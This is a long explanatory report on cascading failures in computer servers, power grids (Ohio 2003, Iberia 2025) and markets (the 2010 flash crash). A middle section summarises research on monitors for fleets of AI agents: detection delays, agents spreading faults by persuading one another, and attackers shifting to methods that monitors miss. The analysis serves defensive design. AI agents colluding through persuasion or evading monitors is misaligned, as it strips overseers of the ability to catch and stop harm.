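- **Backoff.** Each client waits longer before each repeat, for example 4 steps, then 8, then 16. The gaps eventually become long enough for the server to clear its queue, though some clients have to wait longer for an answer.
- **Original requests first.** The server keeps repeats in a separate queue and serves them last. Only 30 originals arrive in each step, so it can answer them all and use the other 5 units on the backlog. Each answer removes the reason for another repeat, and nobody has to wait longer between attempts.

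A longer queue can make a retry storm worse. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that handles 10 requests a second. Clients normally sent 5 a second, gave up waiting after five seconds and retried a request up to five times. Demand rose to 15 a second for ten minutes and then returned to normal. The server recovered when its queue had room for 35 requests, but when the queue had room for 150, it stayed stuck for the remaining half hour of the simulation.

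The likely reason is the time each queue takes to clear. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds, so the server was answering requests that clients had already given up on. A queue of 35 takes three and a half seconds, so every request that enters it is answered in time. A buffer absorbs a disturbance only if the work in it is still worth doing when the server reaches it. Isaacs and colleagues reproduced the stuck state on real cloud infrastructure with a dummy service, where repeats made up a 20 per cent larger share of requests than in the simulation.

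### How stabilising parts destabilise one another

Neither the server nor the clients in the retry storm are faulty. The server will always clear its queue if it receives fewer than 35 messages a step, and the clients will always clear their unanswered requests if answers outnumber new requests. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call such parts stabilising, because each returns to a good state after any shock if its surroundings behave well.

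When answers are late, the clients repeat their requests, which lengthens the server's queue. The server works through the queue in order, so it answers old repeats while new requests wait, and the clients' list of unanswered requests grows. The clients and the server each respond correctly to their own problem but make the other's worse. Leveson's distinction between reliable parts and a safe system also applies here, but the harm comes from a loop, whereas the Mars lander's software misread a single signal.

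Farahbakhsh and colleagues define a metastable fault as a loop of this kind, in which every part can take an action that pushes the next part away from its good state or keeps it away. They proved that, in their model, stabilising parts that can settle down together cannot have a metastable failure without such a fault. The fault does not always lead to a failure, because the parts can also help each other recover. The order of the helpful and harmful actions decides the outcome, and both remedies for the retry storm work by changing that order.

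A feedback loop can include something that no programmer thought to model. In one incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite, the air conditioning failed in a data centre and a processor overheated. A heat-protection program put the machine to sleep. The program that distributes work treated the sleeping machine as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again and the cycle continued.

*Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller model, in which a server completes three requests a round and its clients start repeating requests when more than four are waiting. The system recovers from a spike of eight requests, but a spike of ten leaves it stuck forever, even if no new requests arrive, because the clients add three repeats every round and the server completes only three. The paper proves that a system can get stuck in this way only if it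 contains a loop. Without one, the output depends only on the inputs from a fixed number of recent rounds, so the effect of any spike eventually disappears. An ordinary queue also contains a loop, since requests left over from one round wait for the next, yet it recovers. Finding a loop therefore helps an engineer decide where to look, but is not enough to predict whether the system will fail.

### How quickly a brake must act

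Suppose an error doubles in size every 10 seconds. A brake that acts after one minute allows six doublings, so the error grows to 64 times its original size. If the error doubled every 5 seconds, the same brake would allow 12 doublings, and the error would grow to 4,096 times its original size.

An error that doubles every *d* seconds grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* seconds. If the system can tolerate growth by a factor of *M*, the brake must act within *d* × log₂ *M* seconds. With *d* at 10 seconds and a tolerable growth of 1,000, that is about 100 seconds. Doubling the tolerable growth adds only 10 seconds, while loosening the coupling so that the error doubles every 20 seconds doubles the time available. This is a mathematical argument for looser coupling over stronger defences.

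The time *t* runs from the start of the error until the brake takes effect, including noticing the problem, deciding what to do and doing it. If a person needs five minutes for this, the error would have time to double 30 times, growing about a billionfold, so in practice it would have reached whatever limit the system has. Some errors grow linearly instead. If a program makes one bad payment every second, a brake that takes twice as long allows only twice the damage, and a human supervisor may be quick enough.

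*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, by Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve, derives a similar condition for monitors that watch AI agents, meaning AI models that take actions such as moving money or editing records. The expected time to detect a fault, plus the time to react, must be shorter than the time the system takes to drift out of its safe range. The monitors must also be able to detect the fault, and ordinary fluctuations alone must seldom carry the system out of range. If any of these three conditions fails, no policy for using the monitors will keep the risk within the chosen limit.

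Adding monitors does not necessarily shorten the delay. If six monitors each check once a minute, all at the same time, the error in the first example could grow 64-fold between checks. If the checks are evenly spaced, the longest gap is 10 seconds and the error only doubles. Spacing the checks does not help if all six monitors miss the same kind of error. For that problem, Nagaraj and Lee recommend monitors that observe different things.

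### False and missed trips

A brake that trips on weaker evidence can act sooner, but it also trips more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose a gauge's readings average 0 when a system is healthy and 3 when it is failing, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A circuit breaker checks the gauge once a minute.

| Trip level | False trips per day | Real failures missed at the first reading |
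|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 96 | 7% |
| 2 | 33 | 16% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |

Operators would probably disconnect a breaker that tripped 96 times a day. At a level of 3, the breaker trips falsely about twice a day but misses half of all real failures at the first reading. It usually catches those a minute or two later. If the error doubles every 10 seconds, each minute of delay multiplies it by 64.

Requiring two high readings in a row has a similar drawback. At a trip level of 2, it cuts false trips from 33 a day to fewer than one, but the breaker can never trip on the first high reading. A gauge whose readings scatter less would reduce both kinds of error.

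The right trip level depends on how much harm a missed failure and a false trip would each do. The breaker should trip when the chance of a real failure, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the chance of a false alarm, multiplied by the harm of a needless stop. If a missed failure would do 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the breaker should trip whenever the chance of a real failure is above 1 per cent. This calculation assumes that the choice of level does not change the behaviour being monitored. In markets it may, if traders hurry to sell before a halt they can see coming, which researchers call the magnet effect.

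It also assumes that every false trip does the same amount of harm, which may not be true in a tightly coupled system. In the pool of ten servers, suppose one has failed and a breaker then wrongly removes a healthy one. The load on the other eight rises from 94 to 106 per cent of capacity, and the pool collapses. The same false trip would have done no harm while all ten servers were running.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe a real case from a large gaming platform. A program called a cluster manager kept a minimum number of machines active and checked for a regular signal from each. If a signal stopped, the manager treated the machine as crashed, put it to sleep and woke another. After some machines did crash, the others became too busy to send their signals, so the manager put these working machines to sleep too. Machines went to sleep at once but took time to wake, which left even fewer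 to do the work, and these also failed to send their signals. The number of active machines kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

Their redesigned manager uses the same evidence but delays its harmful action. It wakes a replacement first and puts the silent machine to sleep only after every pending replacement has had time to start, so the delay must be longer than the waking time plus the interval between checks. They proved that the new manager always recovers, assuming that crashes eventually stop, that its commands get through, and that machines stop missing signals as soon as enough of them are active. A brake that removes capacity can be slow if what it removes may still be useful. The doubling error required a fast brake, so a designer has to know which case applies.

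### Why recovery needs a lower load

Returning demand to normal, as an operator would naturally try to do, may not end a retry storm. In the first example, the overload continued even after demand had fallen back to 30 requests a step, below the server's capacity of 35.

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), which also surveys real outages, gives the load below which recovery is certain as the normal capacity divided by the greatest amplification that the feedback loop can produce. If clients may repeat a request at most twice, they can triple the work, and a server with a capacity of 35 is sure to recover only if demand is below about 11.7. The operator may therefore have to turn away more than 60 per cent of normal demand to end an overload that normal demand did not cause. If clients can repeat requests without limit, the formula gives no safe load.

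Lost capacity can also cause amplification. When a program's queue grows, the program may spend more time managing memory and less on requests, so the queue grows further. The formula multiplies the two effects, so if one loop triples the work and another halves the capacity, the safe load falls to a sixth of normal capacity.

The formula's safe load guarantees recovery from any trigger, but a system running above it may still recover from a short one. Huang and colleagues show that it will recover if amplification during the trigger stays below the ratio of capacity to normal load. With a capacity of 35 and a normal load of 30, that ratio is about 1.17, so even a modest number of repeats may be too many. An operator who fixes the trigger quickly may avoid an outage, which is another reason the same fault can be harmless one day and cause an outage the next.

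Operators often accept this risk because avoiding it is expensive. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, which stores recent answers and handles 90 per cent of requests, lets the system serve 3,000 a second. If the cache fails at that rate, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. Limiting the system to 300 requests a second would be safe, but would waste almost all the benefit of the cache. Slack, or unused capacity, is here a continuing expense that someone must keep justifying, whereas Perrow's critics and supporters both treat it as a matter of design.

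A brake therefore needs two settings, one for tripping and a stricter one for releasing. If it releases as soon as the load falls to the level where the trouble began, the waiting work can overload the system again. Isaacs and colleagues list outages at OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among recent metastable failures. They suggest using their models to calculate how much operators should reduce traffic for a system to recover in a given time.

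### Fleets of AI agents that share a model

In most of the models so far, one failure leads to another. Nagaraj and Lee also consider many agents that run on the same AI model, so that a bad update reaches all of them at once. Perrow called this kind of connection common-mode.

In the basic version of Nagaraj and Lee's model, each agent's own small errors cause an average of 0.15 units of harm. There is also a 3 per cent chance of a common shock that inflicts one unit on every agent, so the expected harm per agent is 0.15 + 0.03, or 0.18. They then average the harm over the worst 5 per cent of cases, a measure that banks call expected shortfall. In a large fleet the individual errors average out, so the worst 5 per cent consists of the 3 per cent of cases with a shock and another 2 per cent without. Harm per agent in those cases averages 3/5 + 0.15, or 0.75.

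This figure is a floor that adding agents does not lower. If the agents had no shock in common, the bad cases would shrink towards 0.15 as the fleet grew. The result follows from assuming that the shock hits every agent in full and that all other errors are independent. If half the agents ran on a different model that the shock did not touch, each shock would do half as much damage on average, though the second model could have shocks of its own.

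Agents that react to one another raise the floor. If each adds half of its peers' average harm to its own, the floor doubles, and if each adds nine-tenths, it rises tenfold. The multiplier is 1/(1 − λ), as in the branching model, but here λ is how strongly an agent responds to its peers. Nagaraj and Lee also show that agents that share no model can still fail together if they defer to each other more under stress. They call this increased deference a conjecture and say that no experiment has tested it.

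**Contagion between agents.** Faults can also pass from agent to agent, for example through shared passwords or tools. Nagaraj and Lee assume that agents are linked at random. They multiply the average number of links per agent by the chance that a fault crosses each link to get the average number of agents that one compromised agent infects, which is λ in the branching model. When λ is below 1, outbreaks stay small however large the fleet is. A large outbreak reaches 31 per cent of the fleet when λ is 1.2, 64 per cent when it is 1.6 and 80 per cent when it is 2. Each percentage is also the chance that a fault starting in a random agent causes a large outbreak instead of dying out.

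Dividing the fleet into isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one place. If each failure causes two more on average, four equal groups cut the largest outbreak from 80 per cent of the fleet to 20 per cent, and sixteen cut it to 5 per cent. This works only if failures cannot cross between groups by any route, and technical barriers do not stop agents from persuading each other in ordinary language. If each failure causes an average of 0.8 more through technical links and 0.4 more through persuasion, the total is 1.2. That is above the threshold of 1, so a large outbreak is possible even though neither channel could sustain one alone.

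That sum assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the message, safety depends on the larger of the two numbers, and 0.8 is still safe. Nagaraj and Lee recommend using the sum because it is more cautious. They expect other kinds of network to have a threshold too, but not at exactly the same value.

**Brakes on irreversible actions.** Nagaraj and Lee prove that monitors and circuit breakers that operate while agents are running do not change the probability of an irreversible disaster, regardless of how many monitors there are, how often they check or how much power they have to intervene. If such disasters happen at an average rate of Λ per month, the chance of at least one in *T* months is 1 − e^(−Λ*T*). At a rate of 0.01 a month, this is about 11 per cent over a year. Only prevention, such as taking away an agent's ability to delete a database,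 changes this probability.

The proof assumes that the disastrous action takes no time and that nothing the monitors do while the agents are running affects how often it occurs. The result follows almost directly, since a brake cannot interrupt something instantaneous that gives no warning. Nagaraj and Lee defend the assumption at length and say where it stops applying. If the action takes time to complete, a brake may stop it, and is more likely to do so the longer the action takes relative to the brake's delay. They count a compulsory waiting period before a payment becomes final as prevention, because it changes the action itself and has to be in place beforehand.

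Many irreversible disasters take time and give warning. The meltdown at Three Mile Island could not be reversed, but the operators had more than an hour to save the core. Likewise, a breaker that suspended every agent after the first suspicious payment would prevent later ones, which the theorem's assumption rules out. The theorem is therefore a reason to check how long each dangerous action takes and what comes before it. An oversized order sent to an exchange, for example, may be filled before anyone can react, so a limit that blocks the order is clearly better than an alarm that reports it.

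### Deliberate attack

Nagaraj and Lee devote a chapter to how deliberate failures differ from accidental ones. A faulty update and a sabotaged one do the same damage once they reach the agents, so the common shock and the contagion threshold apply to both. But an attacker can choose things that are left to chance in an accident, including where and when the fault starts and how easily it spreads.

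The shared model becomes a more attractive target as the fleet grows, because a successful attack harms more agents. It is expensive to attack because it is well defended, and the attacker risks retaliation, but above a certain fleet size it is still the better target. That size is smaller for attackers who care more about causing harm than about money or getting caught. If attackers also put more effort into attacking larger fleets, the chance of a shock rises with fleet size. The floor then rises too, until it reaches its maximum, so a larger fleet is more dangerous than a small one.

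Attackers can also undo some of the defences that work against accidents. A fleet in which each compromised agent infects 0.8 others on average is safe from large outbreaks, but an attacker who makes the fault 25 per cent more infectious raises that average to 1, the threshold for a large outbreak. Dividing the fleet into groups limits a fault that starts in one group, but an attacker who can plant it in every group can cause an outbreak as large as in an undivided fleet. Separate passwords and suppliers for each group make this harder.

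Nagaraj and Lee find that better detection can increase the harm from attacks that monitors cannot detect. They assume that the attacker divides a fixed amount of effort between detectable and undetectable methods, so effort moves to the undetectable ones when detection improves. This would not happen if the attacker gave up when detection improved or had no undetectable method. The paper's last point, about incentives, does not depend on the assumption about the attacker's effort. A firm that pays for prevention also protects the firms it could infect, but it ignores this benefit to them when it decides how much to spend. It therefore tends to spend too little, and the shortfall is greatest for the firms best placed to infect others.

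Nagaraj and Lee chose the numbers in their examples for illustration and fitted none of them to a real deployment or market. Their simulations confirm only that the formulas follow from the assumptions. The chance of a common shock is the most important number and the hardest to estimate, because a company may have seen one such event or none. They add that past attacks are a poor guide to this chance, since most attackers want money and have little reason to attack the shared model. Their analysis supports the claim that a large failure can happen without hostile intent, but a system that is safe against accidents may still be vulnerable to someone who has studied it.

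## Investigations of power blackouts

A power grid has two main kinds of brake. A protection relay measures the voltage, current or frequency at one piece of equipment, and opens a circuit breaker to disconnect it when the readings look dangerous. Load shedding cuts off some customers so that the grid can keep supplying the rest. In a large blackout, protecting individual equipment can conflict with protecting the system as a whole.

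Most automatic load shedding responds to frequency. All the generators on a connected grid turn in step, at 60 cycles a second in North America and 50 in Europe. They slow down together when demand exceeds supply, and cutting demand lets them recover. Load shedding worked on 4 November 2006, after German operators switched off a power line over the river Ems to let a cruise ship pass. Other lines overloaded, and relays split the European grid into three parts, leaving the western part short of power. Load shedding cut off millions of households for up to about two hours, but the rest of the grid kept running.

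Voltage varies from place to place, and pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) compares it to the pressure in a gas network. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, measured in megavars, which flows back and forth to sustain the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. A shortage of reactive power lowers the voltage and a surplus raises it. Heavily loaded lines consume reactive power, whereas lightly loaded ones produce it, so cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage.

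### North America, 14 August 2003

The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) estimated the US cost at $4 billion to $10 billion. It traced the failure to northern Ohio, where problems had been building for hours.

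The first failures were in monitoring. The organisation that coordinated the Midwestern grid had a program to estimate the grid's condition, but someone correcting a fault in the program forgot to switch its automatic updates back on. At 13:31 a generator near Cleveland shut down, and the area lost a source of reactive power. At 14:14 the alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron. The operators did not know it had failed, and for more than an hour they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

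Three of FirstEnergy's main 345-kilovolt (kV) lines failed within 36 minutes. Power lines sag as they heat up, and each of these touched a tree that had grown too tall, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating.

| Line | Time of failure | Load as a share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harding–Chamberlin | 15:05 | 44% |
| Hanna–Juniper | 15:32 | 88% |
| Star–South Canton | 15:41 | 93% |

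The relays correctly disconnected these lines, because contact with a tree is a real fault. The power shifted to the remaining lines, as in the load-redistribution model. Smaller 138-kV lines took on much of it, and at 15:39 they began to fail too. More than a dozen had failed within half an hour.

At 16:05:57 a relay disconnected a fourth main line, Sammis–Star, which had no fault. The relay divided voltage by current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result normally means a fault. The relay's widest setting, zone 3, covered faults beyond the end of its own line, as a backup for other relays. But a heavy load at low voltage also gives a low result. If voltage is 90 per cent of normal and current is 130 per cent, for example, the result is 31 per cent below normal. The relay responded to an overload as if it were a distant short circuit.

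Similar relays soon disconnected more overloaded lines in Ohio and Michigan, and power surged around Lake Erie by other routes. About seven minutes after Sammis–Star failed, more than 500 generating units had shut down.

FirstEnergy could have cut off some of its customers by hand. The Task Force estimated that by about 15:46, when operators in the region were beginning to realise how serious the problem was, only a cut of at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout. That is about 2.4 per cent of the demand the blackout eventually cut off. Nobody ordered the cut, and it may already have been too late. As at Three Mile Island, the operators had time to act but did not understand what was happening.

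Automatic load shedding did not act during this hour either, because the rest of the eastern grid kept the frequency close to normal even as Ohio's voltage fell and its lines were overloaded. Load shedding began only after the grid had started to break up, when many generators were already shutting down.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. The lost demand was 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal, according to Digital Substation. More than 50 million people lost power, and restoring it took up to 16 hours in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel's briefing on its findings, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the event as Europe's first blackout caused by overvoltage (voltage that is too high).

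Generators can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage, so they absorbed less whenever they produced less. According to the American electricity research institute EPRI (2025), Spain had long required renewable plants to be able to control voltage but had not used this capability. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

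Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and the panel's briefing give this sequence:

1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, power flows twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This left the lines more lightly loaded, so the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. Only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32.
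2. From 12:32:00 large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW in less than a minute. They therefore absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose faster. Some small solar systems disconnected as well.
3. At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada because of overvoltage, which cut off plants producing 355 MW.
4. At 12:33:16 plants near Badajoz producing 727 MW disconnected. Another 928 MW followed in several provinces over the next two seconds.
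5. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The frequency dropped, and automatic load shedding started.
6. At 12:33:21 relays disconnected the alternating-current lines to France. The direct-current link followed three seconds later, and the Iberian grid collapsed.

The plants that disconnected in steps 3 and 4 were producing 2,010 MW, less than 8 per cent of Spanish demand. The European grid keeps enough reserve to cover a sudden loss of 3,000 MW, but the reserve did not replace the plants' absorption of reactive power. Albustami and Taha (2025), drawing on the panel's findings, report in *The Iberian Blackout* that the Granada plants alone had been absorbing 165 megavars.

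Albustami and Taha describe the cascade as a feedback loop. A plant disconnects when the voltage at its relay rises by more than the margin left below the relay's trip setting. Suppose each 100 megavars of lost absorption raises the voltage at neighbouring plants by 2 kV. Losing 165 megavars would raise it by 3.3 kV. A neighbour with a margin of 3 kV would disconnect, while one with 5 kV would stay on but have only 1.7 kV left. When the first neighbour disconnects, its absorption is lost too, which may raise the voltage enough to trip the second.

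Spanish rules allowed the 400-kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. This left a margin of at most 5 kV. Power Magazine reports that relays at some plants were set to trip at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that others tripped instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. When the Granada transformer tripped, the main grid there was at 417.9 kV. A relay may measure the voltage on the far side of a transformer, where it can be too high even when the main grid is within its limits.

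### Why load shedding did not stop the Iberian collapse

The load shedding worked as designed, but it responded to low frequency, and the frequency fell sharply only after the plants had begun to disconnect. By then Spain and Portugal were already falling out of step with the rest of Europe. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) separates the blackout into initial failures caused by voltage and later ones caused by frequency, and the load shedding could respond only to the later ones.

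Enlit, a trade publication, reports that Spanish government investigators thought load shedding may have added to the overvoltage by reducing the load on the lines. ENTSO-E's panel made the weaker finding that load shedding could not stop the collapse. Load shedding can also disconnect rooftop solar panels along with the houses beneath them, which reduces supply as well as demand.

A brake has to measure the right quantity and take the right action. In Ohio, cutting demand (load shedding) was the right action because it would have relieved the overloaded lines and raised the voltage, but the automatic system measured frequency and started too late. In Spain, the system measured the wrong quantity and also took the wrong action, at least for the first stage of the failure, so more load shedding of the same kind would probably not have helped.

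Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts reactive power automatically, such as generators in voltage-control mode or a STATCOM, could have acted in time. A STATCOM is an electronic device that typically responds within a tenth of a second. The unused shunt reactors could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to decide to connect them and then switch them by hand.

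### Protecting the component or the system

The two blackouts had opposite voltage problems. Sources of reactive power were exhausted before the 2003 blackout (FERC, 2005), whereas Spain had too much reactive power and too little equipment free to absorb it. In both cases, relays protected equipment by disconnecting it when the rest of the grid needed it. When a relay disconnects an overloaded line, the line's load moves elsewhere. A power plant disconnected because of high voltage can no longer absorb the reactive power that is raising the voltage.

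The relays were still needed, because high voltage can destroy equipment and a large transformer can take months to replace. Spain's transmission grid was working again by about 4 a.m. the next day, which would have been very unlikely if the overvoltage had damaged many transformers. A relay has to tolerate enough stress to keep useful equipment connected, but not so much that the equipment breaks. The best setting for a plant's owner may be too cautious for the grid, because the owner pays for damage to the plant while everyone shares the cost of a blackout.

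A relay can also start a blackout by itself. Most of Chile lost power in February 2025 after a malfunction in protection systems disconnected a high-voltage line. Overload cascades like the one in Ohio still occur. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes one that started when a broken wire disconnected a 400-kV line. Generation in part of the grid then fell unexpectedly, and other lines overloaded.

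Relays limited both blackouts by separating the failing area from its neighbours. In 2003 the grid broke into several islands. Those with enough generation to meet their own demand kept some or all of their supply, and most of New England kept its power. In 2025 the disconnection at the French border stopped the loss of synchronism from spreading deeper into Europe, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. It also cut off French support to Spain and Portugal, but they had already lost synchronism, and staying connected would have endangered the French grid. Operators later used the lines to France and Morocco to restart parts of Spain, so keeping the Spanish grid permanently separate would not clearly have been better.

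Neither investigation attributed its blackout to an attack. Both blackouts began in dangerous but undramatic conditions, such as overgrown trees, a failed alarm program or a modest fall in solar output. As at Armagh, the triggers were small compared with the results, but the underlying weaknesses were large. FirstEnergy had neglected its trees for some time, and leaving voltage control unused in Spain was a long-standing choice.

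### What the investigations can establish

Investigators can reconstruct the order of events in a blackout unusually well because grid equipment records voltages and disconnections to a fraction of a second. These records do not always explain why a particular plant disconnected. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that, in October 2025, the investigating panel still did not know the reasons for two important disconnections. At one of them, the recorded voltage was 435.4 kV. This high voltage appeared to explain the disconnection but could have been partly a result of it. The disconnection may already have affected the reading because of how the instruments calculate and time their measurements.

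The panel also had trouble getting data. Power Magazine reports that investigators had to negotiate over access, and that the panel recommended a permanent system for sharing records after future incidents. Nobody was monitoring most small rooftop solar systems. Records from two inverter manufacturers showed that these systems disconnected as the voltage rose, but the records are not enough to determine exactly how many disconnected nationwide.

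Investigators need simulations to test whether brakes that were not installed would have stopped a blackout. The panel found that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that greater inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to keep the frequency steady, would not have stopped Spain and Portugal from falling out of step. The finding about inertia is useful because many early explanations blamed a lack of spinning generators. Both findings depend on how well the model represents thousands of plants, including some with unknown relay settings.

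Albustami and Taha tested a possible new brake, a program that predicts which relays an event will trip and calculates the cheapest fast change in reactive power to prevent it. On four standard test grids, the program found actions that prevented the disconnections whenever it calculated that this was feasible. On a model grid with 2,000 connection points, which reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout, it identified the event that started the cascade. That model was not the actual Spanish grid, and the program has not been used there in daily operation, where data can be missing and equipment can fail to respond.

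A simulation of one blackout cannot measure how often a new brake would act when nothing was wrong. Automatic shunt reactors might have helped at 12:32 in Spain, but operators had disconnected some reactors during the earlier swings because the voltage was low. A control system that switched reactors too readily could have made those swings worse. A simulation also cannot show whether operators would run the grid closer to its limits once they had the extra protection, which was Sagan's general concern about backups.

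Comparing the blackout on 28 April with days when the grid only came close to failing would help to answer these questions, because it could show which differences mattered. pv magazine reports abnormal voltages on 31 January 2025, when they pushed a Spanish nuclear plant to one of its operating limits, and again on 22 and 24 April.

### Remedies and their status in 2026

The most important recommendation after the 2003 blackout was to make the reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties for breaking them. Congress passed a law to do this in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007. NERC, which writes the standards, later added rules for trimming trees near important lines and for preventing relays from tripping on heavy load. The relay standard generally requires relays to tolerate 150 per cent of the line's highest seasonal rating at reduced voltage, which addresses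 the kind of mistake that disconnected Sammis–Star.

The European panel's recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no power to monitor whether anyone follows them. They include automatic switching of shunt reactors, a normal upper voltage limit of 420 kV in Spain, checks on relay settings, and load shedding that accounts for rooftop solar. The panel also wants plants to control voltage actively where they can, and defence plans that respond to rapid changes in voltage as well as frequency.

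Spain has made the most visible progress on voltage control. On 17 March 2026, renewable plants began adjusting their reactive power in real time on instructions from Red Eléctrica, according to pv magazine's *Spain enables 50-plus renewable plants for real-time voltage control* (2026). By the end of October, 15 of the 32.5 gigawatts that could take part had qualified, according to Acosta's *Red Eléctrica habilita ya 15 GW de renovables* (2026). Qualified plants can provide the service but do not necessarily do so all the time.

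Red Eléctrica has meanwhile scheduled more gas-fired plants to keep the voltage stable, and consumers pay for this. Acosta reports that the need for these plants has started to fall. In July 2026 the Spanish regulator, the CNMC, increased the payments for real-time voltage control and created a simpler service for plants that cannot receive instructions continuously. It estimated the variable cost at about €145 million a year if 70 gigawatts of capacity took part, according to El Español's *CNMC modifica procedimientos de operación para incentivar que las renovables participen* (2026).

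New equipment has been slower to arrive. Red Eléctrica proposed spending an extra €607 million to control voltage and damp power swings. The regulator responded by criticising the company for not carrying out investments it had already planned, according to *La CNMC critica la falta de ejecución de las inversiones planificadas* (Monforte, 2026).

Spain also has to be able to restart its grid if the brakes fail again. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator called the 2025 restoration swift and effective. It also found that nobody had ever tested the full procedure and that some of the power stations in the restart plans were unavailable when operators needed them. The regulator told Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely and to keep their maintenance shutdowns from overlapping. The European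 panel had recommended realistic restart tests at least every three years.

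## Investigations of trading failures

Exchanges record every order and trade, so investigators can reconstruct a trading failure about as precisely as they can a blackout. In the United States, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures markets and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the stock market. The two agencies have published detailed accounts of a market-wide crash in 2010 and a software error that cost one firm about $460 million in 2012.

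### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices fell 5 to 6 per cent in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes two linked crises, the first in the E-mini and the second in individual shares. The E-mini is a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to insure against a fall.

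News about Greek debt had already weakened the market. Standing orders to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m. New York time. These orders give a market slack because they absorb sales without much change in price.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. It set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell the same number of contracts, partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price and time.

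1. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very rapidly and seldom hold much for long, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a holding of about 3,300.
2. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce this holding. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in those minutes, about a third of the total volume.
3. The higher volume made the sell program sell faster, although lasting buyers had probably not yet taken up what it had already sold. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes.
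4. From 2:45:13 high-frequency traders were mostly passing contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Standing buy orders fell to about $58 million, and the price dropped another 1.7 per cent.
5. At 2:45:28 an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers placed new orders and the pressure to sell eased. The price steadied when trading resumed, and soon began to rise.

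The strength of the volume feedback depends on how many times each contract is traded before it reaches someone who keeps it. If this takes five trades, counting the program's own sale, each contract the program sells adds five to the volume, so the program sells another 0.45 of a contract in the next minute. With 12 trades, it sells another 1.08. These figures correspond to λ in the branching model. Above about 11 trades, λ exceeds 1, and each round of selling is larger than the last until the program runs out of contracts. The calculation makes the simplifying assumption that all the reselling happens within a minute, but it shows why volume was a poor guide to what the market could absorb. A price limit would have stopped the program as the market fell.

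In *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), the chief executive of the exchange's parent company described the last moments before the pause to regulators in more detail. The price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent, in half a second. Nearly half of that drop took five thousandths of a second and came from stop orders, which become sales automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. No human supervisor could have acted fast enough to serve as a brake.

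The program kept selling after the pause, at more than twice its earlier rate, and sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51 while the price was rising. So the pause apparently worked by giving buyers time to return. The recovery began as trading resumed, which is good evidence for this, but one case cannot rule out that buyers would have come back at those prices anyway.

### Pauses that removed the buyers

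Individual shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to rise. Many trading firms' systems were built to pause after a sudden price move so that staff could check for faulty data or unusual risks. These pauses began at about 2:45. Some firms then reduced the amount they offered to trade, and a significant number withdrew altogether. The pauses protected individual firms but together took buyers out of the market, much as relays disconnected useful power plants in Spain.

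Some shares had only stub quotes left, which are token quotes that dealers post at prices far from the market to meet a duty to quote at all times. Automatic orders traded against these quotes at prices as low as one cent and as high as $100,000. The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the shares' prices at 2:40.

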